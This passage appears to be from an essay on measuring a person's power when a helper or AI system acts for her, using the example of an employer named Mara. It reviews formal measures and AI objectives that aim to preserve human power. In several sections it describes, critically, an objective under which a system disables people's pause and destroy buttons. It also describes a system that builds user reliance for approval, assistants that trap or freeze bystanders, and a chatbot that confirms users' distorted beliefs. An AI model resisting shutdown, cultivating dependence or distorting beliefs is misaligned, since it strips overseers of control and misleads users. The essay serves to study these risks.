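Discounting every wish that somebody else has influenced would be too strict. Mara's friend may have influenced her too, by telling her how much time his own payroll program saves him, and advertising, schools and parents influence nearly everything people want. Lukes and Haglund observe in *Power and Luck* that people's wants may come from deception or from giving up on what seems out of reach, and that treating all wants as "preferences" only avoids the problem of measuring how far someone's wants are her own. A reasonable test for Mara is whether she would still want the program if she knew what the system had said to her and why. She probably would if its remarks were true and she would have been glad of them, but probably not if it had invented the error rates.

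How well the system seems to do also depends on when we measure people's wishes. Suppose 30 of the hundred employers want a program on Monday, the system sends all hundred the same remarks, and by Wednesday 90 want one. It then gives everybody a program. That matches what 90 of them wanted on Wednesday, but only 30 on Monday. Monday's wishes aren't necessarily the better standard, since some of the 60 who changed their minds may have learned something true. But if we look only at Wednesday's wishes, we can't tell whether the system gave these employers what they already wanted or first persuaded them to want it.

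Sen's accident victim is a useful comparison because he formed his wishes before he met the doctor. We would think quite differently of a doctor who chose the treatment first, persuaded the patient it was right once he woke up, and wrote in the notes that he had done what the patient would have chosen.

A button to cancel the program would protect Mara from a system that had misjudged her, but much less from one that had spent two days persuading her, because by Wednesday she would not want to press it.

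## Measuring power when another agent carries out the request

Suppose Mara can pay her staff using either a payroll program or a spreadsheet, and prefers the program in some months and the spreadsheet in others. Each month she asks a helper for one of them. The helper delivers the one she asked for with probability p, and the other one otherwise. An AI system that nearly always follows instructions has a p close to 1. A helper who ignores her and tosses a coin has a p of 0.5, and one who always does the opposite has a p of 0.

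Real helpers sometimes refuse, do bad work or deliver nothing, which this model leaves out. Even so, several well-known measures differ on how much power Mara has in it.

### What Mara can guarantee

Game theorists say that a person is effective for an outcome if she can guarantee it whatever everyone else does. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg developed this idea in social choice theory. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) proposed a logic for reasoning about it, and *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) presents a later version in which the formula [C]φ means that the group C is effective for φ.

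If the helper is a friend who can deliver whichever he likes, Mara is not effective for either the program or the spreadsheet, because he could respond to a request for one by delivering the other. She can guarantee only that she gets one of the two, which she would get anyway. Mara and her friend together are effective for either outcome, but so is the friend alone, so by this standard the power is entirely his.

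The answer changes if the friend has to decide before he hears the request. Suppose he is going away and sets up his computer to reply to Mara's message, either with the file she names or with the other one. She doesn't know which setting he chose, and he doesn't know which file she will name. Neither of them alone can guarantee that she gets the program, but together they can, so the power belongs only to the pair.

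Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, study how such results depend on the order in which agents choose. In one example, an agent wins if her choice matches another agent's. She can guarantee a win if she chooses second and knows the other's choice, but not if they choose at the same time. Similarly, if Mara finds out how her friend set up his computer, she can get either file by naming the right one. If he instead decides after reading her message, he can guarantee either file, but she no longer can. Newman and colleagues show that, once the order is settled, either a group can force a result or everyone else can prevent it.

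Most helpers decide after they hear the request, so this way of measuring power usually attributes the power to them. But we can also treat the helper's behaviour as fixed. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier logic, ATL with Strategy Contexts, in which a formula can fix one agent's strategy before we ask what the others can do. If we fix the helper's strategy as "deliver whatever Mara asks for", Mara is effective for both the program and the spreadsheet. She could guarantee neither before, and the change comes only from our new assumption about her helper.

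Effectivity is also all or nothing. If there is one chance in a thousand that the helper delivers the wrong file, Mara can't guarantee the right one, so she is no more effective with this helper than with one who picks the file by tossing a coin. This standard suits someone designing a voting system that must withstand every possible opponent, but it's much too strict for deciding whom to ask for a payroll program.

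### Handing over control

*Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) sets out a logic for describing what happens when one agent gives power to another. The logic represents the world as a list of statements that can be true or false, each controlled by exactly one agent. One statement might be "Mara gets the program". If it is false, she gets the spreadsheet.

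At first the friend controls this statement, and he can give that control to Mara. Doing so doesn't change whether the statement is true, so a spreadsheet that was on its way is still on its way until she decides otherwise. But she can now make the statement true or false, and he no longer can. On this account, a helper who says "whatever you like" has not transferred anything, because he could still send the wrong file. An automatic system that he cannot override comes much closer to a transfer.

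In this logic, an agent controls a statement only if she can make it true and can also make it false while the rest of the world stays the same. If we hold fixed the behaviour of the relative who writes a program for Mara whatever Mara does, Mara is effective for getting a program but doesn't control whether she gets one.

Van der Hoek and colleagues also prove that a group can bring about a combination of true and false statements exactly when its members could hand everything they control to one of them, who could then bring it about alone. So saying that Mara and her friend can get the program together means that Mara could get it alone if he handed her everything he controls. It doesn't mean that he has done so or ever will.

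The paper calls the ability to make a statement true or false first-order control, and the ability to decide who has that control second-order control. In the basic logic, anyone who has one also has the other. Human societies don't always work this way, because we may let somebody make a choice for us without wanting them to pass that choice on to a stranger. The paper therefore sketches an extension that lists separately who can set each statement and who can reassign control of it.

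This extension describes many AI services rather well. Mara decides whether the system produces a program or a spreadsheet, so she has first-order control. The supplier can close her account or give it to someone else, so it has second-order control. If we asked only who decides what the system produces this month, we would overlook the supplier.

### The difference her request makes

Probabilities let us distinguish a helper who is nearly always reliable from one who tosses a coin. We can apply Dahl's subtraction to Mara's two possible requests. If she asks for the program, she gets it with probability p, and if she asks for the spreadsheet, she gets the program with probability 1 − p. The difference is

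p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

With a helper who complies nine times out of ten, this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Barry's decisiveness also depends on what happens if she says nothing. Suppose the helper then picks one of the two options at random. Her luck is 0.5, her success when she asks is p, and her decisiveness is p − 0.5, which is 0.4 with the same helper. In this model, it is always half of Dahl's figure, because saying nothing gives her a chance of success exactly midway between the chances that the two requests give her.

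### Empowerment as channel capacity

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which borrows from communication theory. The capacity of a channel, such as a noisy telephone line, is the largest amount of information that can reach the other end. *Empowerment* (2013) defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what its sensors register later. In Mara's case, her request is the signal, her helper is the channel, and the file she receives is the output.

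The amount of information that gets through is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know her request, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know it:

I(request; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome given request)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Empowerment is the largest value that I can take, whatever the frequencies with which Mara makes her two requests. Because this helper treats both requests alike, the largest value occurs when she makes them equally often. There is then one bit of uncertainty beforehand, and her empowerment is

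1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, then h(p) is about 0.47, so her empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If p is 1, knowing her request removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so her empowerment is one bit. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state. It's also zero when p is 0.5, because her request doesn't change the odds.

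Mara doesn't have to ask for anything to have this kind of power. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the measure concerns an agent's potential actions, meaning what it can send over the channel but doesn't have to. In this respect empowerment resembles the dispositional accounts of power. Mara also doesn't have to choose her requests at random. The equal frequencies are only used to calculate the capacity, and a real employer would ask for whichever file she wanted that month.

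Empowerment depends on what we count as an outcome. If the helper always delivers a spreadsheet but lets Mara choose from eight colours for its border, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment over the finished file, three times as many as when she could choose between a spreadsheet and a program. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives a larger example, in which a person has three moves. She has 9 bits of empowerment with an assistant that lets her flip any of seven switches unrelated to her goals, but only about 3.7 bits with one that lets her reach any of her four possible goals.

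One remedy is to measure only the parts of the world that Mara cares about. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects what the agent wants to control. Mara's sensor could register the type of file and ignore the border. But somebody has to decide what the sensor registers, which brings her goals back into a measure that was supposed to work without them.

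### Individual power as attainable goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham start from goals instead. For each goal a person might have, they ask how likely she would be to attain it if she were pursuing it. With the exponent they recommend, her individual power is

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

where C₁ is her probability of attaining the first goal, C₂ her probability of attaining the second, and so on. (Their full version also reduces these probabilities when a goal takes longer to reach, and counts the state she is already in as a goal attained. The calculations here leave out both.)

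Mara has two possible goals, a program and a spreadsheet. If she asks plainly for the one she wants, she gets it with probability p, so her individual power is log₂(2p²). When p is 1, her power is 1 bit. When p is 0.9, it is log₂ 1.62, or about 0.70 bits.

The logarithm lets us add the power from independent choices. Suppose Mara has a second perfectly reliable helper, who will paint her office blue or green, whichever she asks for. She can then choose among four combinations of payroll and paint, so her individual power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, one from each helper.

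The exponent rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham think a person has more power if she can choose between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses, and they prove that this and their other axioms require an exponent greater than 1. They suggest 2 for symmetry. Someone who can choose with certainty between k goals scores log₂ k, whatever the exponent. If each goal instead comes about with probability 1/k whatever she does, they consider her powerless and "nature" all-powerful, so they think she should score −log₂ k, which only an exponent of 2 gives. This argument is rather loose, since the idea of power doesn't require the two extremes to have equal and opposite scores.

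### Four helpers compared

Here are the results for helpers with four different values of p:

| p | Dahl's difference | Decisiveness (luck 0.5) | Channel capacity (bits) | Individual power, asking plainly (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | undefined |

The columns use different scales, so the 0.8 and the 0.70 can't be compared directly. But every measure of Mara's power is highest when the helper is perfectly obedient and falls when the helper makes mistakes. Channel capacity falls especially fast. One mistake in ten lowers it by nearly half a bit, because someone who sees only the file can no longer be sure which file Mara asked for.

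Mara's request makes no difference with the coin-tossing helper, or with a stubborn helper who always writes a program. In both cases, Dahl's difference, her decisiveness and her channel capacity are all zero. But her individual power rises from −1 with the coin-tossing helper to log₂(1² + 0²) = 0 with the stubborn one, because she is then certain to get the program in the months when she wants one. So individual power partly measures how well her helper's habits happen to suit her, which Barry would call luck.

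Heitzig and Potham interpret a case where the same outcome is certain whatever a person does as one where neither the person nor nature has any power. That may be right for a landslide that nobody can start or stop. It is less convincing for the stubborn helper, who seems to have all the power over which file the person gets.

How the helper fails also matters. Suppose that one time in ten he delivers nothing, instead of the wrong file. Mara is still 90% likely to get what she asks for, so her individual power is still 0.70 bits. But her channel capacity rises from 0.53 to 0.9 bits, because any file that arrives is the one she asked for. This helper may be much better in practice, because Mara can see at once that she needs to ask somebody else, whereas she might not notice a wrong file until Friday.

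Mara can make mistakes too. Suppose the helper is perfect, but she clicks the wrong button one time in ten. The channel from her clicks to the files is still perfect, so her empowerment is a full bit. Her individual power falls to 0.70 bits, because it depends on how she would behave when pursuing a goal. Individual power is probably the more useful measure for anyone who wants to know what she can get done, but it doesn't distinguish her mistakes from her helper's.

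The measures also disagree on randomly generated situations. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* reports a simulation of 50,000 such situations, each with eight possible actions and five possible outcomes. The simulation ranked the situations in groups of 50, by empowerment and by a quantity that increases with individual power (here with an exponent of 1). The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Every outcome was a possible goal, and people always took the action most likely to achieve theirs, so the simulation left out useless choices like border colours and requests that have the opposite effect.

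### A helper who always does the opposite

The most surprising figure in the table is the channel capacity of 1 bit when p is 0. In that case, Mara always gets the spreadsheet when she asks for the program, and the program when she asks for the spreadsheet. Yet measured by empowerment, she has as much power as if the helper always obeyed her.

Information measures how well we can work out one thing from another. If we know that Mara asked for the program, we know for certain that she will get the spreadsheet, so her request carries one full bit of information about the outcome. Capacity ignores which request goes with which outcome, so a helper who complies one time in ten has the same capacity as one who complies nine times in ten, about 0.53 bits. Dahl's difference distinguishes the two, with −0.8 for the first helper and 0.8 for the second.

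*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves a similar result for goal revelation, which is how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Rearranging which goal leads to which outcome leaves goal revelation unchanged, even if the person then never gets what she wants. In one example, a person has a 0.9 probability of attaining whichever of two goals she pursues. When the goals are swapped, that probability drops to 0 and her individual power goes to minus infinity, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

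Empowerment does give the right answer, however, if Mara knows that her helper always does the opposite of what she asks. She can then ask for a spreadsheet when she wants a program, and vice versa. Because she can attain either goal with certainty, her individual power is 1 bit, the same as her empowerment. Individual power is undefined in the table only because we assumed that she asks plainly for what she wants.

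Whether she has full power or none therefore depends on what she knows. A better-informed person could have used the same helper perfectly, but that doesn't help her if she has to pay her staff on Friday and has no time for a second request. If she makes a request every month, she will probably learn how the helper responds after one or two. Empowerment measures what she could do if she understood her helper, while individual power measures what she could do given how she actually asks.

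For Mara to get the file she wants by asking for the other one, the helper must also reverse her request rather than her wish. An AI system might instead read her email, work out which file she wants and send the other one. Asking for the opposite file wouldn't help her, because the system ignores her request. An onlooker could infer what she wanted from what she received, so goal revelation is a full bit, but for any given wish her requests make no difference. In game theory terms, the helper with the fixed habit chooses first and Mara can respond, while this system chooses after it knows what she wants.

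### What each measure holds fixed

How much of the power each measure assigns to Mara depends on what we hold fixed. Effectivity holds nothing about the helper fixed, so all the power goes to the person who makes the final choice. If we fix the helper's strategy as obedience, the power is Mara's. Dahl's difference, decisiveness and empowerment treat p as a fixed fact about her situation, and individual power also needs an assumption about how she asks. None of these measures can show that we were right to count the helper's compliance as part of Mara's power, because we decided that when we chose what to hold fixed.

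If the helper always complies, Mara has 1 bit of empowerment. If we instead fix her request and let the helper choose which file to deliver, he has 1 bit of empowerment over the same outcome. These scores rest on different assumptions about whether he complies, so it would be a mistake to add them or to conclude that each person has half the power. The sum would be 2 bits, but there are only two possible outcomes, and Mara and the helper can't both get their way if they disagree. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the single-agent definition of empowerment doesn't extend directly to several agents who interact.

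The logic of transferred control avoids counting the same power twice, because only one agent controls each statement at a time. However, it can't represent a helper who usually complies but might not, because in this logic he has either handed over control or he hasn't.

The probability p that Mara's friend does what she asks depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose he is cooperative half the weeks and does whatever she asks, and is contrary the other half and does the opposite. Averaged over his moods, p is 0.5 and her empowerment is zero. If we hold this week's mood fixed, p is either 1 or 0, and her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. Dowding's definition of power would average over the moods because they are another person's preferences.

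The right figure for what Mara can do depends on whether she can tell what mood he is in. If she can, she gets the file she wants every time. Otherwise, a single request has only an even chance of getting it. But if she has ten requests to make this week, she can use one to find out his mood and then get what she wants from the other nine. This test is much less useful with an AI system whose supplier might change its behaviour before her next request without telling her.

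## AI systems designed to increase human power

To be useful to Mara, an AI system normally has to work out what she wants. In assistance games, a common model of this problem, the system starts out uncertain about her goals and learns about them by watching what she does. It can easily learn the wrong goals. If Mara spends Monday reading about payroll programs because a friend mentioned one, her system might replace a spreadsheet she was happy with. Some researchers think a system should instead try to increase people's power, whatever they want to use it for. Such a system would make sure Mara could use either a payroll program or her spreadsheet, and let her choose.

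The idea grew out of work on empowerment, a measure of how much information a person's actions can carry about what happens later. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) and Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) then developed assistants that increase an approximation of a simulated user's empowerment without modelling the user's goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It uses a model's uncertainty to find the points where a person has a real decision to make, and trains an assistant to help her reach them. For Mara, the assistant might write the routine part of a payroll file and stop where she has to choose how to pay overtime.

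### Power that includes the system's own help

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham also refuse to guess people's goals, because goals change and behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. But they replace empowerment with individual power, which depends on how likely a person would be to attain each goal she might have. The system therefore still needs to model how Mara would act if she had a given goal, and how the world would respond.

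Suppose the goal is a working payroll program by Friday. The system simulates Mara pursuing it and calculates her chance of success. The outcome of each step depends on her action, other people's actions, and the system's own policy. If the system would write a working program nine times out of ten when asked, her chance is about 0.9, even though she can't program. Her score measures an extrinsic ability, which includes the system's compliance.

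The system chooses its policy using a score that depends on that policy. It can do this without circularity because every interaction in the paper's model eventually ends, so the system can decide what it would do at the last step and work backwards.

The system then combines the power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Here I₁ and I₂ are two people's individual power in bits, and ξ sets how strongly the system avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, P is about 0.68 if Mara has 3 bits and her neighbour has 1, but 1 if they have 2 bits each. The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit of choice. If two people start with 1 bit each and one loses hers, no gain for the other, however large, can make up for it. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three people can't make up for a fourth person losing her last bit.

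The system also adds up power over time, giving extra weight to periods when people have little of it. It favours actions with high scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham want this because the system's model may be wrong and their measure almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power.

### Asking for confirmation and making commitments

One consequence is that the system sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys. Suppose Mara wants it to delete either last year's payroll records or this year's, and she names the wrong year one time in ten. The system can decide in advance how many times she must give the same instruction. If she contradicts herself, they start again. Each instruction takes time, and a goal that she reaches one step later counts for 1% less. Heitzig and Potham's formula then gives these values for her chance of getting what she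 wants, with the discount for delay included:

| Instructions required in all | Mara's discounted chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The system does best to require two instructions before acting: an order and a confirmation. If Mara made a mistake only one time in a hundred, it would do better to obey at once. If she made a mistake three times in ten, it would require three instructions. If she were wrong half the time, confirmations would give the system no information, so it would require only one instruction. A system that maximised empowerment would never ask for confirmation, because empowerment doesn't account for her mistakes.

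The system would also limit the number of choices it offers. Suppose Mara tends to pick the option she wants, but less reliably as the menu gets longer. On one setting of the model, she picks the one she wants 88% of the time from two options, 60% from six and 28% from twenty. Her individual power is about 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. So the system would offer her about six options.

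It would also make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how a system will react. Suppose Mara would like it to pay her staff directly but fears that it might also change their hours. If it would never do that, it loses nothing by committing not to, and Mara can stop doing the wages by hand. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if a perfectly rational person thinks the system might do anything it hasn't ruled out, the system does best by committing to what it would have done anyway. The person's power increases only because they now know the system's policy.

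### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also consider whether such a system would let people switch it off. In their model, a person has power y while the system is running and helping her, and a smaller power x when it isn't. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because she can then choose whether the system runs, and a destroy button adds another. The system assigns probability p to her pressing the pause button at each opportunity, and probability q to her pressing the destroy button. She can undo a pause but not destruction.

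With y = 100 and x = 90, the system leaves the pause button working if p is below about 1/11. A pause lowers the person's power by roughly 10 bits while it lasts, and having the button adds about 1 bit all the time, so the button is worth keeping if she uses it less than about a tenth of the time. The system's objective also penalizes periods of low power, which lowers this limit slightly. But the system disables the destroy button unless q is very small, because destruction would permanently end its help.

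The limit on pausing exists only because the model counts the system's help as part of the person's power. If we counted only what Mara can do alone, her power would be 90 whether or not the system was running. Pausing would not reduce it, so the system would leave the button working however often she pressed it. When the help is counted, the system accepts fewer pauses as its help becomes more valuable. If we keep y at 100, set the inequality parameters to 1 and apply the same formulas, the limit on p is about 50% when the help is worth 2 bits, 9% when it is worth 10, and 1% when it is worth 50.

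This is worrying because the help can become more valuable either when the system gets better at payroll or when Mara gets worse at it. A system that has let her forget how to do the wages by hand has more reason to disable its pause button than one that taught her to program.

Counting the system's help explains less of the result about the destroy button. Even if the help is worth nothing, the formulas imply that the system disables this button once q is above about 1%. After destroying the system, Mara can no longer choose whether to pause or destroy it, so she loses the 2 bits that those choices were worth. This seems a poor reason to keep a machine, since few people who wanted to get rid of something would mind losing the option to do so once it was gone.

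The exact figures also depend on a questionable step in the proof. The proof scores each moment by raising the number of bits to a negative power, but the paper's earlier definition of the objective raises 2 to a negative multiple of the number of bits. Under that definition, again with the parameters set to 1, losing 10 bits is far more serious, and the system would accept pauses only if p were below about one in a thousand. The argument still supports the same general conclusion, but 1/11 is not a good guide to how a real system would behave.

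The model also treats pauses as simply happening at a certain rate. In practice, Mara would probably pause a system because it had started doing something wrong. Its help might then have no value or negative value, and a system that still valued it at 10 bits would resist her for no good reason.

### Planning for failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that, at each step, it has some chance of becoming unable to act, temporarily or permanently. They want this chance to be greater than 1 minus the system's discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance would be more than 1% per step, so the system would expect fewer than 100 steps, on average, before becoming unable to act.

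This gives it a reason to care about what people can do without it. Suppose it can either write programs for Mara, which gives her 10 bits while it works and 2 after it fails, or teach her, which gives her 8 while it works and 6 after it fails. If it expects never to fail, writing the programs scores higher. If it expects not to be working for half the period, teaching her scores higher, because she averages 7 bits instead of 6. The objective also gives extra weight to periods of low power, which favours teaching even more.

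In a stronger version, the system assumes it might become corrupt and start working to reduce human power. It then has to plan so that people could cope with a hostile version of itself. This should make it more likely to leave the destroy button working, since Mara is better off with no system than with one that works against her. However, the paper doesn't recalculate the button example on this assumption.

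Both remedies depend on the failure rate the designers choose. A very low rate leaves the system's behavior mostly unchanged, while a very high rate may lead it to spend its time preparing people for its absence instead of helping them.

Heitzig and Potham also admit that the system may gain more power than the people it serves. For example, it might share all its research findings with Mara, but only the system might understand some of them well enough to use them. They say it's debatable whether this is a problem if human power increases as well. Emerson's theory gives a reason to think it is. The more Mara depends on the system's help, the more power the system or its supplier has over her, and her own score doesn't show this.

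Some manipulation is also expected from AI systems designed to increase human power. If two firms would each cooperate only if they expected the other to, the system might give both false beliefs about each other so that both get what they want. One proposed remedy is to penalise the system for any gap between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts.

All of this is theory so far. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, includes a learning experiment in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. But it says tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings are still "crucially needed".

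### Counting only what people can do without the system

We could avoid the problem with the pause button by counting only what people could do without the system, so that only help such as teaching would raise the score. However, this would leave out most of what makes such systems valuable. Someone who can't use his hands may be able to run a business by talking to an AI system, but on this measure the system has given him no power unless he could keep running the business without it. Sen's disabled woman, who can go out whenever she likes because helpers always take her, would likewise count as housebound.

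The measure would also miss harm that lasts only while the system is running. If the system locked Mara out of her bank account but would restore her access when it shut down, what she could do without the system would stay the same.

The meaning of "without the system" is also unclear. Mara may have forgotten how to do the wages by hand, in which case she would fail on Friday if the system disappeared tonight, but would have managed if it had never existed. We need to compare these two cases to find out what she has lost.

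Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proposes a measure that accounts for both unaided ability and help. He considers an AI system that can only give advice. Mara, the person it advises, follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what she would have done without it. He compares the best result she can guarantee, whatever the system says, with what she could have achieved alone at the start. He then gives separate credit for advice that actually helps.

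Suppose Mara gets 80% of her payslips right by herself and follows the system's advice on 30% of them. If the advice were always wrong, she would get 0.7 × 80% = 56% right, 24 percentage points fewer than she would alone. If the advice is in fact always right, she gets 56% + 30% = 86% right, so the system's credit is 30 points. She is then 6 points better off than she would be alone, but the share she can guarantee regardless of the advice has fallen from 80% to 56%. A single figure for her chance of success would show only the 6-point improvement.

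The fraction ε can also grow, because the system's own messages can build reliance. Oberman imagines a system whose reward is its user's approval. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units now, because it is slightly less useful, but it raises ε by 0.01 and so adds 0.01 units to every later round. If later approval is discounted by 5% per round, sending such a message at the start of a 15-round session adds about 0.097 units over the later rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session it adds about 0.102, so the best policy for the system in this example builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

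Oberman concludes that resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and that a firm cap on ε limits how much of her guarantee Mara can lose. The cap seems safer, because wiping a system's memory after 15 rounds may not make Mara any less inclined to trust it the next morning. Neither safeguard restores skills she has lost through disuse, and he acknowledges that his measure leaves out this loss because it always compares her with the person she was at the start.

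### Helping one person at another's expense

Mara's assistant could also increase her power by reducing someone else's, for instance by booking the only meeting room every morning in case she needs it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They simulated five-by-five grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal on reaching it. The assistant can move the boxes, which block their way.

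They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, measured over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's current goal and help her reach it. Neither aim takes the bystander into account. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment than she would have with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened, with 100 randomly generated layouts for each kind of assistant:

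| What the assistant can do | Aim: the user's empowerment | Aim: the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two aims gave similar results when the assistant could reach only nearby boxes. When it could do more, increasing the user's empowerment harmed the bystander much less than pursuing the user's goal did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as interference. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for her movements and had less reason to stop them.

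Assistants also harmed the bystander without freezing anyone. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Others built a narrow passage and stood in it. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant didn't free her because the user never needed to go there.

In the last case, leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowering her only because the assistant is compared with one that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free her by accident. It would not count if the comparison were with having no assistant. The experiment therefore measures failure to help as well as interference. The simulated bystanders never learned to avoid or resist the assistant, though real people might.

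Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this aim in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did significantly worse at reaching her goals. Heitzig and Potham's objective would also count the bystander, and would give her extra weight if she had less power than the user. It should therefore reward the system for freeing someone from a corner, though probably with a similar loss to the user.

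### Whether people's beliefs, values and actions remain their own

Even if an AI system gives Mara a lot of power, she may do things that don't reflect what she cares about. Suppose she is angry with the friend who forgot to write her program, and asks the system for a message to send him. It writes something cruel, she sends it word for word, and she regrets it within the hour. Her individual power was high throughout, because the system would have written a kinder message if she had asked, but the message she sent hardly reflected what she cares about.

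In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases like this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI system Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. This definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". If Mara forgets how to do the wages by hand, she isn't disempowered in this sense unless she needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values. They compare losing such a skill to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

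Individual power gives almost the opposite results. It covers every goal Mara might have, so her score needn't change if the system talks her into wanting a payroll program. One advantage is that the system would gain nothing by making her want whatever it was about to deliver, but it would also have no direct reason to avoid persuading her.

The researchers couldn't usually observe people's values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. In a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a person's beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The system had often enthusiastically confirmed something the user already suspected, such as a conspiracy against her.

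The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Mara's request for a message to her friend is therefore much more worrying than her request for a payroll program.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or made confrontational accusations because of them. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that appeared to conflict with their values, such as sending a message drafted by the system and then saying "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since the study examined each conversation separately and many people who regret a message won't tell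 the system.

Users' ratings offer little protection against disempowerment. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, but below average where they had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of new models, a change in who was giving ratings, or users' growing willingness to confide in the system.

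Developers often train AI systems using a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This did not reduce the share of disempowering responses or increase it much.

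## When an outcome produced by a helper is the person's own accomplishment

Suppose Mara has a 90% chance of getting a payroll program by Friday if she asks her AI system for one. Her sister, after a year of evening classes, has a 90% chance of writing one herself by then. If we count the system's compliance toward Mara's power, the two have the same power to get a program. But if both have one on Friday, the sister has clearly accomplished more.

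Credit depends on how the outcome came about, not just on how likely it was. Abizadeh's farmer had a machine that gave her power over whether it rained, but it rained without the machine, so she can't take credit for the rain.

### Success through one's own ability

Ernest Sosa explains credit with the example of an archer. A gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course, and then a second gust blows it back, so that it hits the target. The shot was skilful and accurate, but it wasn't accurate because it was skilful. Sosa calls a shot "apt" only if its accuracy is due to the archer's skill. He likewise treats knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's competence. John Greco similarly holds that a person deserves credit for a success if her own abilities are an important part of the explanation for it.

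The idea also applies to payroll programs. The sister's program works because she can program, while Mara's works mostly because the AI system can. Mara's description of what a payroll has to include may also be part of the explanation.

Jennifer Lackey gave a well-known counterexample in *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007). Morris, a visitor to Chicago, gets off his train and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city extremely well and gives perfect directions, which Morris believes without hesitation. Morris now knows where the tower is, but his belief is true mainly because the stranger knows Chicago. Morris only chose a plausible person to ask and understood the answer.

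Lackey uses the case to set up a dilemma. If an ability has to be a large part of the explanation, Morris gets no credit, and theories that equate knowledge with creditable success imply that he doesn't know where the tower is. If a small part is enough, people who are right by luck get credit too. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time is also using a real ability, the ability to read clocks.

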